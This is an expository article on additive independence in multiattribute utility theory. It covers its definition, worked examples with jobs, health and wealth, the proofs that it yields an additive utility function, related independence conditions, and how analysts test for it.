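# Additive independence: when preferences over several attributes allow an additive utility function

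## What additive independence requires

Additive independence is a condition on a person's preferences over uncertain outcomes that have several attributes, such as jobs that differ in salary and days of leave. It holds when the person's preferences depend only on the chance of each salary and the chance of each amount of leave, not on which salary comes with which amount of leave. Under expected utility theory, this condition is met exactly when an analyst can calculate the utility of every job by adding one number for its salary to another for its leave.

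Additive independence requires a person to be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for each attribute and differ only in how the attributes are paired. Suppose a firm will toss a coin to decide which of two postings a new employee gets. Under Plan A, heads brings $80,000 with 30 days of leave and tails brings $50,000 with 10 days. Under Plan B, heads brings $80,000 with 10 days and tails brings $50,000 with 30 days. Both plans give an even chance of either salary and an even chance of either amount of leave, so additive independence requires the employee to be indifferent between them. Some people would be. But someone who wants the higher salary mainly to travel will prefer Plan A, because they need free time to use the money, and someone who dreads getting both the low salary and the short leave will prefer Plan B.

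### The condition

In decision theory, salary and leave are attributes, and an outcome gives a level for each attribute. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and these probabilities make up its joint distribution. The marginal probability of a given salary is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes with that salary. The marginal distribution of salary lists these sums and contains no information about leave.

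The following example applies the probabilities from an example in *Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968) to jobs. One lottery gives high salary and long leave with probability 0.1, high salary and short leave with probability 0.3, and low salary and short leave with probability 0.6. The marginal probabilities are 0.4 for high salary and 0.1 for long leave. A second lottery gives high salary and short leave with probability 0.4, low salary and long leave with probability 0.1, and low salary and short leave with probability 0.5. It has the same marginal probabilities, but never gives high salary and long leave together.

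The theory also needs a way to rank lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used expected utility. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, and the preferred lottery is the one with the larger sum of utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains these numbers using a scale on which the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely, as with temperature, but any other change to the numbers could reverse the ranking of some pair of lotteries.

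Additive independence means that a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal distribution on every attribute. Replacing a lottery with another that has the same marginals therefore never changes its rank, so the person's preference between any two lotteries, even ones whose marginals differ, depends only on their marginal distributions.

The simplest case needs two levels of each attribute, x and x′ for one and y and y′ for the other. The person must be indifferent between

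- a 50–50 lottery over (x, y) and (x′, y′), and
- a 50–50 lottery over (x, y′) and (x′, y).

Plans A and B have this form. Two lotteries are a matched pair if they have the same marginal distributions but combine the levels differently. For two attributes, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, define additive independence as indifference between the two 50–50 lotteries for every choice of the four levels. Fishburn reports that, for a person who maximises expected utility, this implies the general condition, provided that every combination of levels is a possible outcome.

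For more than two attributes, von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, represents a lottery as a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each of several equally likely events. Under additive independence, shuffling the entries within a row makes the lottery neither better nor worse. For example, one of von Winterfeldt's gambles pays 10 gallons of gasoline and 8 pounds of ground beef on heads and nothing on tails. Shuffling the beef row produces a gamble that pays the gasoline on heads and the beef on tails. If additive independence holds, the person must like the two gambles equally.

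Fishburn thought there was no general reason why a sensible person's preferences should satisfy additive independence. Suppose one lottery gives, at even odds, steak both tonight and tomorrow or lobster both nights, while another gives, at even odds, steak then lobster or lobster then steak. Additive independence requires indifference between the two, but someone who enjoys variety will reasonably prefer the second. Fishburn therefore treats transitivity (if you like a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, then you like a at least as much as c) as a guideline for consistent choice, but additive independence as a simplifying assumption. Anyone who relies on it should check that it holds in each case.

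### Health and wealth

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gives an example of ordinary preferences that violate additive independence. An agent is either healthy or not and either wealthy or not. Being both has utility 5, being only healthy has utility 2, being only wealthy has utility 1, and being neither has utility 0.

Suppose health and wealth each have an even chance and vary independently, so that each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. If the agent instead gets both or neither, each with probability 1/2, expected utility rises to (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. The marginal distributions are the same in both lotteries, but the agent prefers the second, so additive independence fails. If the agent instead gets exactly one of the two, each with probability 1/2, expected utility falls to (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

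Additive independence fails here because wealth adds 3 to the utility of a healthy agent but only 1 to that of a sick one. If the utility of having both were 3 instead of 5, wealth would always add 1, health would always add 2, and all three lotteries would have an expected utility of 1.5.

### Two weaker conditions

Bacchus and Grove's agent violates additive independence but satisfies a weaker condition, utility independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others when a person's preferences among lotteries over that attribute stay the same whatever levels the others are fixed at. This agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of health whether rich or poor, and the gamble with the better chance of wealth whether sick or well. Health and wealth are therefore each utility independent of the other.

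With only two levels per attribute, utility independence is a weak condition. For health, it requires only that the person prefer good health at both levels of the other attribute. With three levels, it also restricts attitudes to risk. Suppose the utilities of a low, middle and high salary are 0, 2 and 10 when leave is short, and 10, 18 and 20 when leave is long. With short leave, this person prefers a coin toss between the low and high salaries (expected utility 5) to the middle salary for certain (2). With long leave, they prefer the certain middle salary (18) to the coin toss (15). Salary is therefore not utility independent of leave. But leave is utility independent of salary, because there are only two lengths of leave and the longer one is better at every salary. Unlike additive independence, utility independence can therefore hold in only one direction.

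The same person also satisfies preferential independence, a still weaker condition. It holds when preferences among sure outcomes that differ only in some attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. This person prefers more salary at either length of leave, and more leave at any salary. People do violate even this condition. In Abbas's example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the best thickness of peanut butter depends on how much jelly there is.

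Additive independence implies utility independence, which in turn implies preferential independence. If utility is a sum, fixing the leave adds the same constant to the expected utility of every lottery over salary, so it doesn't change their order. A sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1, so whatever holds for all lotteries also holds for sure outcomes. The converses are false. The salary numbers satisfy preferential independence without utility independence, and health and wealth satisfy utility independence without additive independence. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) gives general formulas for utility independence that include the additive utility function as a special case.

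### Why additive trade-offs are not enough

It is tempting to think that if a person trades attributes off additively when nothing is uncertain, additive independence must follow. It does not.

Medical decision analysts often describe the result of a treatment by the patient's quality of life and the number of years lived at that quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and a patient's utility is quality multiplied by years. Ten years at quality 0.5 have utility 5, twenty years at quality 1 have utility 20, and both twenty years at 0.5 and ten years at 1 have utility 10. As Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out, taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, here the logarithm of quality plus the logarithm of years. Because a larger number has a larger logarithm, the sum ranks all sure outcomes of positive quality and length exactly as the product does. The patient's preferences among these outcomes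 are therefore additive.

Now suppose the patient chooses between two 50–50 lotteries that give the same chances for each attribute taken separately. The lottery over (0.5, 10) and (1, 20) has expected utility (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5, and the lottery over (0.5, 20) and (1, 10) has expected utility (10 + 10)/2 = 10. The patient prefers the first, which pairs the longer life with the higher quality of life, so additive independence fails.

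The mistake was to replace the product with its logarithm. Abbas distinguishes a value function, which only has to rank sure outcomes correctly, from a utility function, whose expected value has to rank lotteries correctly. Any increasing transformation of a value function is also a value function for the same preferences. For a utility function, we can change only the zero and the unit, so the logarithm of this patient's utility is not a utility function for this patient. A second patient whose utility is that logarithm would rank all sure outcomes as the first does, but would be indifferent between the two lotteries, since the average of log 5 and log 20 is log 10. Only the second patient satisfies additive independence, so questions about sure outcomes cannot show whether a patient satisfies it.

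Additive independence can also fail in the opposite direction. Abbas considers a person who cares about the total of this year's and next year's income, with next year's discounted, and who is averse to risk in that total. Without the discount, if each year brings either $100,000 or nothing, a coin flip that decides which year is the good one gives a total of $100,000 for certain. A flip that decides whether both years are good or neither is gives a total of $200,000 or nothing. The person's value function is additive, but they still prefer the first lottery, which separates the good years. In an experiment on choosing apartments that von Winterfeldt ran in 1971, subjects' preferences also fitted an additive model when the outcomes were certain, but systematically violated additive independence when the apartments were prizes in gambles.

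### Statistical independence and the independence axiom

The word "independence" does a lot of work in this field, and two of its other uses invite confusion.

Additive independence is a property of preferences, whereas statistical independence is a property of the world or of somebody's beliefs about it. Health and wealth are statistically independent if learning that a person is wealthy leaves the probability of health unchanged. They are correlated in most populations, but a person with additively independent preferences can accept this and ignore it when comparing options. Preferences can also fail to be additive when the attributes are statistically independent. Suppose Bacchus and Grove's agent has health with probability p and wealth with probability q, independently of each other. The agent's expected utility is 2p + q + 2pq. Because of the 2pq term, raising the probability of health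 by 0.1 adds 0.2 to expected utility if the agent is sure to be poor and 0.4 if the agent is sure to be rich.

The independence axiom of expected utility is also different from additive independence. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the axiom's history and state it in several versions. In one version, a person who prefers lottery P to lottery P′ must also prefer a mixture of P with any third lottery to the same mixture with P′ in place of P. The axiom does not refer to attributes, and it applies even when money is the only thing at stake. Every agent who maximises expected utility obeys it, including the agent with health and wealth and the patient with quality and years, both of whom violate additive independence.

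The usual argument for the independence axiom does not carry over to additive independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reasoned that the possible results of a lottery cannot complement one another because only one of them occurs. But the attributes of a single outcome occur together, so they can be complements. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate this with left and right shoes. A person who gets a left shoe on heads and a right shoe on tails has the same chance of each shoe as someone who gets the pair on heads and nothing on tails, but is plainly worse off. In von Winterfeldt's table, the independence axiom applies to the columns, which are events, and additive independence applies to the rows.

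### Fishburn's definition and the later names

People were adding up attribute scores long before anyone had stated what this assumes about gambles. Fishburn (1965) begins *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* by complaining that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence among the attributes, often without acknowledging it, although nobody had satisfactorily defined such independence in terms of gambles over complete outcomes. By the late 1960s, according to Fishburn, analysts had used additive utilities to choose corporate strategies, evaluate product defects and assign electronic equipment to ships.

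Fishburn's 1965 paper defined independence between attributes as indifference between special pairs of gambles. This turned the claim that attributes are independent into one about choices, which a person's answers could contradict. Fishburn then derived the additive utility function from this definition with very few other assumptions. The utility function must be of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, but it need not be continuous or smooth, and the attributes can be of any kind, such as a job's location or its salary.

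Fishburn called the condition "independence", but there are many independence conditions, so more specific names replaced it. Von Winterfeldt lists them. "Marginality" comes from Raiffa's 1969 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*. "Value independence" comes from a 1974 paper by Fishburn and Keeney. It is the least suitable name, because "value function" now commonly means a ranking of sure outcomes, and the condition is not about such rankings. "Additive independence" is the term in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook.

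## Why the condition implies an additive utility function

If an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries have equal expected utility. Additive independence therefore gives one equation for each matched pair of lotteries, and the additive form follows almost immediately from a well-chosen pair.

### Two attributes

Pick any outcome as a reference and call it (x₀, y₀). For jobs it might be $50,000 with 10 days of leave. Let (x, y) be any other job. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook proof, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales also use, compares

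- a 50–50 lottery over (x, y) and (x₀, y₀), and
- a 50–50 lottery over (x, y₀) and (x₀, y).

Both lotteries give an even chance of x or x₀ and an even chance of y or y₀. They are a matched pair, so the person must be indifferent between them:

½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y).

Doubling both sides removes the halves. The zero of a utility scale is ours to choose, so we can set u(x₀, y₀) = 0, and what remains is

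u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

The term u(x, y₀) depends only on the salary, because the leave stays at y₀ whatever job we started with. Likewise u(x₀, y) depends only on the leave. So the utility of any job is the utility of its salary at the reference leave plus the utility of its leave at the reference salary.

For the converse, suppose that u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y). The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over all outcomes, of p(x, y) times f(x) + g(y). Now collect the terms that contain the same salary x. Together they multiply f(x) by the sum of p(x, y) over all lengths of leave, which is the marginal probability of x. Doing the same for leave gives

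expected utility = Σ p(x)f(x) + Σ p(y)g(y),

where p(x) and p(y) are marginal probabilities. The joint probabilities have dropped out, so two lotteries with the same marginal distributions have the same expected utility, and the person is indifferent between them.

The first half of the proof used only 50–50 lotteries, and only pairs that include the reference outcome. This is enough to yield an additive function, and the converse then gives indifference between all lotteries with the same marginals, whatever their probabilities. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, turns this into an exercise about building a bridge whose cost and completion time are uncertain. If the reference is $100 million and 4 years, we only need to check for indifference between a 50–50 lottery over the reference and some other cost and time, and the 50–50 lottery that swaps the two times.

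### Any number of attributes

With n attributes, a chance of 1/n does the work of the coin toss. Suppose jobs also differ in the length of the commute, z, and compare

- a 1/3 chance of (x, y, z), and the reference (x₀, y₀, z₀) otherwise, with
- a 1/3 chance each of (x, y₀, z₀), (x₀, y, z₀) and (x₀, y₀, z).

In both lotteries the salary is x with probability 1/3 and x₀ with probability 2/3, and the same goes for leave and commute. The person must be indifferent. Setting the utility of the reference to 0 and multiplying by 3 gives

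u(x, y, z) = u(x, y₀, z₀) + u(x₀, y, z₀) + u(x₀, y₀, z).

For n attributes, one lottery gives the original outcome with probability 1/n and the reference outcome otherwise. The other gives an equal chance of each of the n outcomes that take one attribute from the original outcome and the rest from the reference. Equating their expected utilities and multiplying by n leaves a sum of n terms that each depend on one attribute. The converse holds because we can collect the terms of the expected utility one attribute at a time.

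Fishburn reaches the same sum by splitting off one attribute at a time using only 50–50 lotteries, so an analyst never has to ask about other probabilities. An even chance of (x, y, z) or the reference must be as good as an even chance of (x, y₀, z₀) or (x₀, y, z), so u(x, y, z) = u(x, y₀, z₀) + u(x₀, y, z). A similar pair of lotteries then splits u(x₀, y, z) into a term for leave and a term for commute. With n attributes, this takes n − 1 splits.

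Analysts usually rescale the result. Take the worst level of each attribute as the reference, and give the outcome that is best on everything a utility of 1. Let k₁ be the utility of the best salary with everything else at its worst. This is the scaling constant for salary. Dividing u(x, y₀) by k₁ gives a function u₁(x) that runs from 0 to 1. With leave treated in the same way,

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y).

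At the best outcome, u₁, u₂ and u all equal 1, so k₁ + k₂ = 1. With n attributes, all the scaling constants together sum to 1. If Bacchus and Grove's agent had a utility of 3 for health and wealth together, as additivity requires, instead of 5, the constants would be 2/3 for health and 1/3 for wealth.

The preferences determine the one-attribute functions almost completely. Fishburn proves that we can add a different constant to each function, but that we must multiply all of them by the same positive number. Doubling the salary function alone would give salary more weight relative to leave, so the functions would represent different preferences.

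None of this requires continuity, but the standard theorem for sure outcomes with three or more attributes, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales state it, requires restricted solvability. This means roughly that we can adjust a single attribute until one outcome is exactly as good as another. We can do this with money but not with the number of rooms in a flat. With lotteries, we can adjust a probability instead, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale already depends on such adjustments.

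### Utility independence and the constant k

If we assume only mutual utility independence instead of additive independence, meaning that each attribute is utility independent of the other, the utility function can differ from the additive form in only one way, and a single number measures the difference. Keeney (1971) derives this result in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*.

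Fix the leave at y. As a function of salary, u(x, y) must rank lotteries over salary exactly as u(x, y₀) does. Two utility functions that rank lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and unit, so

u(x, y) = a(y)u(x, y₀) + b(y), where a(y) is positive.

Putting x = x₀ shows that b(y) = u(x₀, y), because u(x₀, y₀) = 0. The same argument with salary and leave exchanged gives

u(x, y) = c(x)u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀).

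Both expressions equal u(x, y), so we can set them equal to each other and rearrange:

[a(y) − 1] / u(x₀, y) = [c(x) − 1] / u(x, y₀).

The left side does not contain x and the right side does not contain y, so both must equal a constant, k. (Where u(x₀, y) is zero, a(y) is 1, and the next step still holds.) Hence a(y) = 1 + k·u(x₀, y), and substituting this into the expression for u(x, y) gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k·u(x, y₀)·u(x₀, y).

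On the scale from 0 to 1, the best outcome gives k₁ + k₂ + kk₁k₂ = 1. So k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂), and

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x)u₂(y).

Keeney first derived this for smooth utility functions, from a condition on their curvature. But the proof uses only the fact that changing the fixed level rescales the utility function, so Keeney could assume that fact directly and drop the smoothness requirement.

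Bacchus and Grove's agent has a utility function of this form. Dividing the utilities by 5 gives k₁ = 0.4 for health and k₂ = 0.2 for wealth. The coefficient of the product is 0.4, so k = 0.4/(k₁k₂) = 0.4/0.08 = 5. When more of each attribute is better, a positive k means the attributes are complements, as they are here, and a negative k means they are substitutes.

The size of k is harder to interpret, because it depends on the range of outcomes. For the patient whose utility is quality of life multiplied by years, k is 3 if quality runs from 0.5 to 1 and years from 10 to 20. If years run from 5 to 20 instead, k is 7, although the patient's preferences have not changed. In the additive case, however, k is 0 on the original range and stays 0 on any smaller range within it.

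### When one indifferent pair is enough

Under mutual utility independence, one matched pair can settle whether utility is additive. Take any salaries x and x′ and any lengths of leave y and y′. In the formula for u, the one-attribute terms cancel and only the product survives:

u(x, y) + u(x′, y′) − u(x, y′) − u(x′, y) = kk₁k₂[u₁(x) − u₁(x′)][u₂(y) − u₂(y′)].

The left side is twice the difference in expected utility between the two lotteries of the pair. If the person is indifferent between them, the left side is zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. The scaling constants are positive, and neither bracket is zero if the person cares about the difference between x and x′ and between y and y′, so k = 0. The utility function is then additive everywhere, including at levels that the pair did not involve.

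Without mutual utility independence, indifference between a single pair of lotteries does not establish that utility is additive. The person in the earlier example has utilities of 0, 2 and 10 for a low, middle and high salary with short leave, and 10, 18 and 20 with long leave. For the low and high salaries, the two sums are 0 + 20 and 10 + 10, so this person is indifferent between the lotteries. For the low and middle salaries, the sums are 0 + 18 and 10 + 2, so the person is not indifferent. An analyst who asked only about the low and high salaries would wrongly conclude that utility was additive.

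### Keeney's theorem for three or more attributes

If each of three attributes is utility independent of the other two and we assume nothing else, Abdellaoui and Gonzales show that the utility function needs four separate interaction coefficients: one for each pair and one for all three together. Keeney found conditions under which a single coefficient, k, replaces all four, and published the theorem in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974).

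Choose one attribute, say salary. The theorem requires that

- salary is utility independent of all the other attributes, and
- for each other attribute, salary and that attribute as a pair are preferentially independent of the rest, so that trade-offs between the two do not depend on the levels of the others.

The utility function must then be either additive,

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

or multiplicative,

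1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

With two attributes, multiplying out the brackets gives the formula from the previous sections, but the two-attribute theorem requires each attribute to be utility independent of the other.

According to Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, the function is additive if the scaling constants sum to 1. If they sum to less than 1, k is positive, and if they sum to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0. Setting every attribute to its best level gives the equation 1 + k = (1 + kk₁) … (1 + kkₙ). For example, if three attributes each have a constant of 1/7, then k = 7, since both sides equal 8.

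The number of conditions equals the number of attributes, so Keeney's six-attribute study of Mexico City's airport facilities needed six. Six are enough even though six attributes have dozens of subsets that might or might not be utility independent. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, explains how a few conditions imply the rest. If salary is utility independent of the rest, and salary and leave together are preferentially independent of the commute, then salary and leave together are also utility independent of the commute. By the same reasoning, salary and commute together are utility independent of leave. These two sets overlap in salary, and Keeney proves that when two utility-independent sets overlap, their union, their intersection and the parts outside the intersection are all utility independent. That covers leave alone, commute alone, and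 leave and commute together, so no subset remains to be checked.

Because the same k determines every interaction, a single indifferent pair is again enough to show that the whole function is additive. The matched pair must vary two attributes and hold the others fixed, and the person must care about both differences.

### Utilities without bounds

There is another route from utility independence to the additive form, and it involves no matched pairs. Rewrite the two-attribute formula so that everything containing u₁ stands together:

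u(x, y) = k₂u₂(y) + k₁[1 + kk₂u₂(y)]u₁(x).

Suppose u₂ is unbounded above and below. If k is positive, the bracket becomes negative when u₂(y) is low enough, and if k is negative, it does so when u₂(y) is high enough. So unless k = 0, the person's preferences over x reverse at some levels of y.

For Bacchus and Grove's agent, kk₂ is 1, so the bracket is 1 + u₂. If the wealth scale included debt, the bracket would be −1 at a debt with u₂ = −2. If the formula still held there, the agent would prefer sickness to health. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, prove the general result using a weaker version of utility independence that lets preferences reverse as the fixed levels change. They show that if utility is unbounded above and below, either preferences over some attributes reverse or the additive form holds. Ordinary utility independence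 rules out reversals, so the additive form must then hold.

The result matters most for theoretical models in which an attribute such as wealth can take any value. An applied analysis usually fixes a worst and a best level for each attribute, and k can then differ from zero without any reversal.

### Combinations that cannot occur

The proofs combine attribute levels from different outcomes, so they require every combination of levels to be a possible outcome (a full product set). Many real sets of options do not meet this requirement.

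Suppose three firms each have offices in two cities: A in London and Paris, B in Paris and Rome, and C in Rome and London. The attributes of a job are its firm and its city. Any two firms share only one city, so exchanging the cities of two jobs never gives two other jobs that exist. There are therefore no 50–50 matched pairs, and a person cannot violate the 50–50 condition. Their utility may still not be additive. Let each firm have its headquarters in the city named first, and let a job have utility 1 at headquarters and 0 elsewhere. An equal chance of the three headquarters jobs has expected utility 1, while an equal chance of the other three jobs has expected utility 0, although both give the same probability of each firm and each city.

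Fishburn explains that on such sets we need the full condition, not just its 50–50 version. In 1970 Fishburn published proofs that the full condition is enough for finite sets, and for two attributes when each lottery has finitely many outcomes. Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, reports a 1971 proof for any subset of a product set and any number of attributes, also for lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

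One of Fishburn's examples shows why that last restriction matters. The possible outcomes are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. Utility is 0 when the two levels are equal and 1 when they differ. This utility function is additive, with u₁(x) = x and u₂(y) = −y. Suppose a lottery gives (2, 2) with probability 1/2, (4, 4) with probability 1/4, (8, 8) with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Every outcome has utility 0, so the expected utility is 0. But the expected value of u₁ is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, and that of u₂ is minus infinity, so their sum is undefined.

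An analyst can often avoid the problem by asking about combinations that do not exist. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that the relevant outcomes are those the person can imagine, and most people can imagine firm A opening an office in Rome. However, the additive function then depends partly on preferences about jobs that nobody can have.

### Without expected utility

Both halves of the theorem also assume that the person maximises expected utility. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, thought that decision theory could do little to help anyone who didn't maximise it. Theorists have since developed alternatives, including anticipated utility, now better known as rank-dependent utility. In this theory a person ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and distorts their probabilities before using them as weights. For example, an even chance of the better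 of two outcomes might get a weight of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the worse one.

Such a person can violate additive independence even if their utility function is additive. Suppose each of two attributes adds 1 to utility when it is good. A 50–50 lottery between both being good and neither being good has the value 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A 50–50 lottery over which one is good has the value 1, because the total is 1 either way. The person prefers the second lottery because of the weights, even though the attributes don't interact.

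*Decomposition of multivariate utility functions in non-additive expected utility theory* (1994) shows in general that, under anticipated utility, if preferences depend only on the marginal distributions, then the utility function is additive and the person does not distort probabilities. The same example shows why. Let w(p) be the weight of a probability p of the better outcome, with p at most one half. A chance p of having both attributes good, and otherwise neither, has the value 2w(p). A chance p of having only the first good and an equal chance of having only the second good has the value w(2p). The marginals are the same, so w(2p) must equal 2w(p). Using different probabilities p and q for the two attributes gives w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q). A weight that rises from 0 to 1 can satisfy this for all p and q only if w(p) = p.

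A preference within a matched pair is therefore evidence against an additive utility function only if the person maximises expected utility. People often do not, but their utility functions can still be additive. *Multiattribute utility theory without expected utility foundations* shows that characterisations of multiattribute utility remain valid under theories built to fit people's actual choices. However, people who distort probabilities violate additive independence whatever their utility function, so a different condition must characterise additive utility for them. *Multiattribute Nonlinear Utility Theory* derives related decompositions for two theories that weaken the independence axiom, one of which does not require preferences to be transitive.

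## How to test for additive independence

No finite set of questions can prove that a person satisfies additive independence, because the condition covers every possible matched pair of lotteries. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer therefore treat tests as a way to rule out models that are clearly wrong. They advise analysts to ask about choices that are easy to judge and most likely to reveal a violation if one exists.

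The first step is to set a range for each attribute, from its worst level to its best, that covers every option the person might face. Suppose an employee is comparing jobs that pay $60,000 to $100,000 and offer 10 to 30 days of leave. The worst job then pays $60,000 with 10 days of leave, and the best pays $100,000 with 30 days.

### Weaker conditions first

A failure of either preferential or utility independence rules out additive independence, and the questions that reveal such failures are simpler.

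To test for preferential independence, the analyst asks about sure outcomes, such as whether a higher salary is better at every length of leave. With three or more attributes, asking about one attribute at a time is not enough. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer imagined renting a home near a large city and ranked the options themselves. With a high-speed transit line nearby, they preferred a farm an hour's drive from work to a city apartment 20 minutes away. Without the line, they preferred the apartment. Yet they always preferred the farm to the apartment when the drive was the same, and the shorter drive when the home was the same. An analyst could find the violation only by asking them to trade off the home against the drive.

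To test for utility independence, the analyst asks about lotteries over one attribute while holding the other fixed. For example, the analyst fixes leave at 10 days and asks the employee what certain salary would be as good as a coin toss between $60,000 and $100,000. This salary is the certainty equivalent of the coin toss, and Keeney shows that under utility independence it does not depend on the level of the other attribute. If the employee answers $78,000, the answer should still be $78,000 when leave is 20 or 30 days. The analyst repeats the question with other pairs of salaries, then fixes salary and asks about lotteries over leave.

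A person can pass the first check and fail the second. In another of von Winterfeldt and Fischer's examples, you choose between $15 for certain and an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. If you also get a colour television whatever happens, you may take the gamble, because the television would console you for a loss. Without the television, you may prefer the $15. You want more money in both cases, but your willingness to risk it depends on whether you get the television.

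*Multiplicative Utility Functions* says that decision makers should be able to answer these questions, partly because none of them involves a lottery in which two attributes vary. The test for additive independence is harder in this respect because it does involve such lotteries.

### The paired lotteries

The usual test, which Keeney and Raiffa's textbook gives, is a matched pair of 50–50 lotteries. The employee chooses between

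- a mixed lottery over ($100,000, 10 days) and ($60,000, 30 days), and
- an all-or-nothing lottery over ($100,000, 30 days) and ($60,000, 10 days).

Indifference between the two lotteries supports additivity. A preference for the mixed lottery suggests that salary and leave are substitutes, and a preference for the all-or-nothing lottery suggests that they are complements.

Asking people to explain their preferences also helps. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer describe a gamble whose prizes are a car, either a 1973 Porsche or a 1961 Volkswagen, and a sum of money. One version pairs $4,000 with the Porsche, and the other pairs it with the Volkswagen. They expect most people to prefer the second version because it gives a fairly good result either way, while the first might leave them with an old, rusty car and without the $4,000. Someone who gives this reason has considered the car and money together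 and is violating additive independence deliberately. The analyst should respect that preference and drop the additive model.

The analyst can also measure how strong the preference is by keeping the mixed lottery fixed and changing the probability of the best job in the other lottery until the employee is indifferent between the two. Under additive independence, that probability is 0.5. A probability further from 0.5 indicates a stronger interaction.

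### How many pairs to ask about

If salary and leave are mutually utility independent, one pair of lotteries is enough, because a single constant determines how the two attributes interact at all levels. Otherwise, the number of pairs needed grows quickly.

Five salaries and four lengths of leave make 20 possible jobs. An additive utility function has one number for each salary and one for each length of leave. One of these nine is redundant, because we can add a constant to every salary number and subtract it from every leave number. That leaves eight free numbers to determine 20 utilities, so additivity imposes 12 separate equations. Each indifferent pair supplies one equation, so the analyst needs at least 12 pairs. In general, a grid of m₁ by m₂ levels needs at least (m₁ − 1)(m₂ − 1) pairs.

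This many pairs is also enough if each pair uses two neighbouring salaries and two neighbouring lengths of leave. The equation for any wider pair is the sum of the equations for the small pairs inside it, so an expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between the two options in every small pair must also be indifferent between the two in the wider pair.

With more attributes, the analyst varies two at a time and repeats the questions with the others fixed at different levels. Three attributes with three levels each require 20 pairs of lotteries, and six require 716. That is too many to ask about, so in practice analysts rely on utility independence to reduce the number. Under the conditions of Keeney's theorem for three or more attributes, one pair is again enough, but checking each condition takes several more questions.

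### Why the extremes are not enough

Without utility independence, a pair at the extremes can miss an interaction, as the earlier example with three salaries showed. There, a middle salary revealed it, but a middle level of one attribute is not always enough. Let x be the salary as a fraction of the way from $60,000 to $100,000, let y be the same for leave, and suppose the employee's utility is

u = x + y + x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

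This employee always prefers more salary and more leave. The last term is zero whenever either attribute is at its best or worst level, so the worst job has utility 0, the best has 2, and the two jobs that are best on one attribute and worst on the other have 1 each. Both lotteries in the test therefore have an expected utility of 1, and the employee is indifferent between them. The employee would still be indifferent if the test used a middle salary but kept leave at 10 or 30 days, because the last term would still be zero.

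Next we replace the best levels with the middle ones, $80,000 and 20 days. The middle job has utility ½ + ½ + 1/16, so an even chance of the middle job or the worst job has expected utility 17/32. An even chance of ($80,000, 10 days) or ($60,000, 20 days) has expected utility 16/32. The employee prefers the first lottery, so additive independence fails.

The test at the extremes missed this because interactions in different parts of the range cancelled out. With salaries of $80,000 and $100,000, and leave still at 10 or 20 days, the employee prefers the mixed lottery by the same margin.

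Questions about utility independence would have revealed the problem, but only if they included a middle level of leave. This employee's certainty equivalent for a coin toss between $60,000 and $100,000 is $80,000 with 10 or 30 days of leave, but about $77,500 with 20 days. An analyst should therefore use at least three levels of each attribute in both kinds of test.

### A worked assessment

Suppose another employee has passed the checks for mutual utility independence. The analyst offers $100,000 with 10 days of leave for certain, or a gamble that gives the best job with probability p and the worst job otherwise. The employee is indifferent when p is 0.7. If the certain option is instead $60,000 with 30 days of leave, the employee is indifferent when p is 0.5.

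These probabilities are the scaling constants, k₁ = 0.7 for salary and k₂ = 0.5 for leave. They sum to 1.2, not to the 1 that additivity requires, so

k = (1 − 0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 × 0.5) ≈ −0.57.

The negative sign means that salary and leave are substitutes. Raising leave from 10 to 30 days adds 0.5 to utility at the lowest salary but only 0.3 at the highest.

The analyst can now use the paired lotteries to check the employee's answers. The mixed lottery has an expected utility of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 and the all-or-nothing lottery has 0.5, so the employee should prefer the mixed one. If the analyst raises the probability of the best job in the all-or-nothing lottery, the employee should become indifferent when it reaches 0.6. An employee who says they are indifferent at 0.5 has contradicted an earlier answer, and the analyst should go back over the questions.

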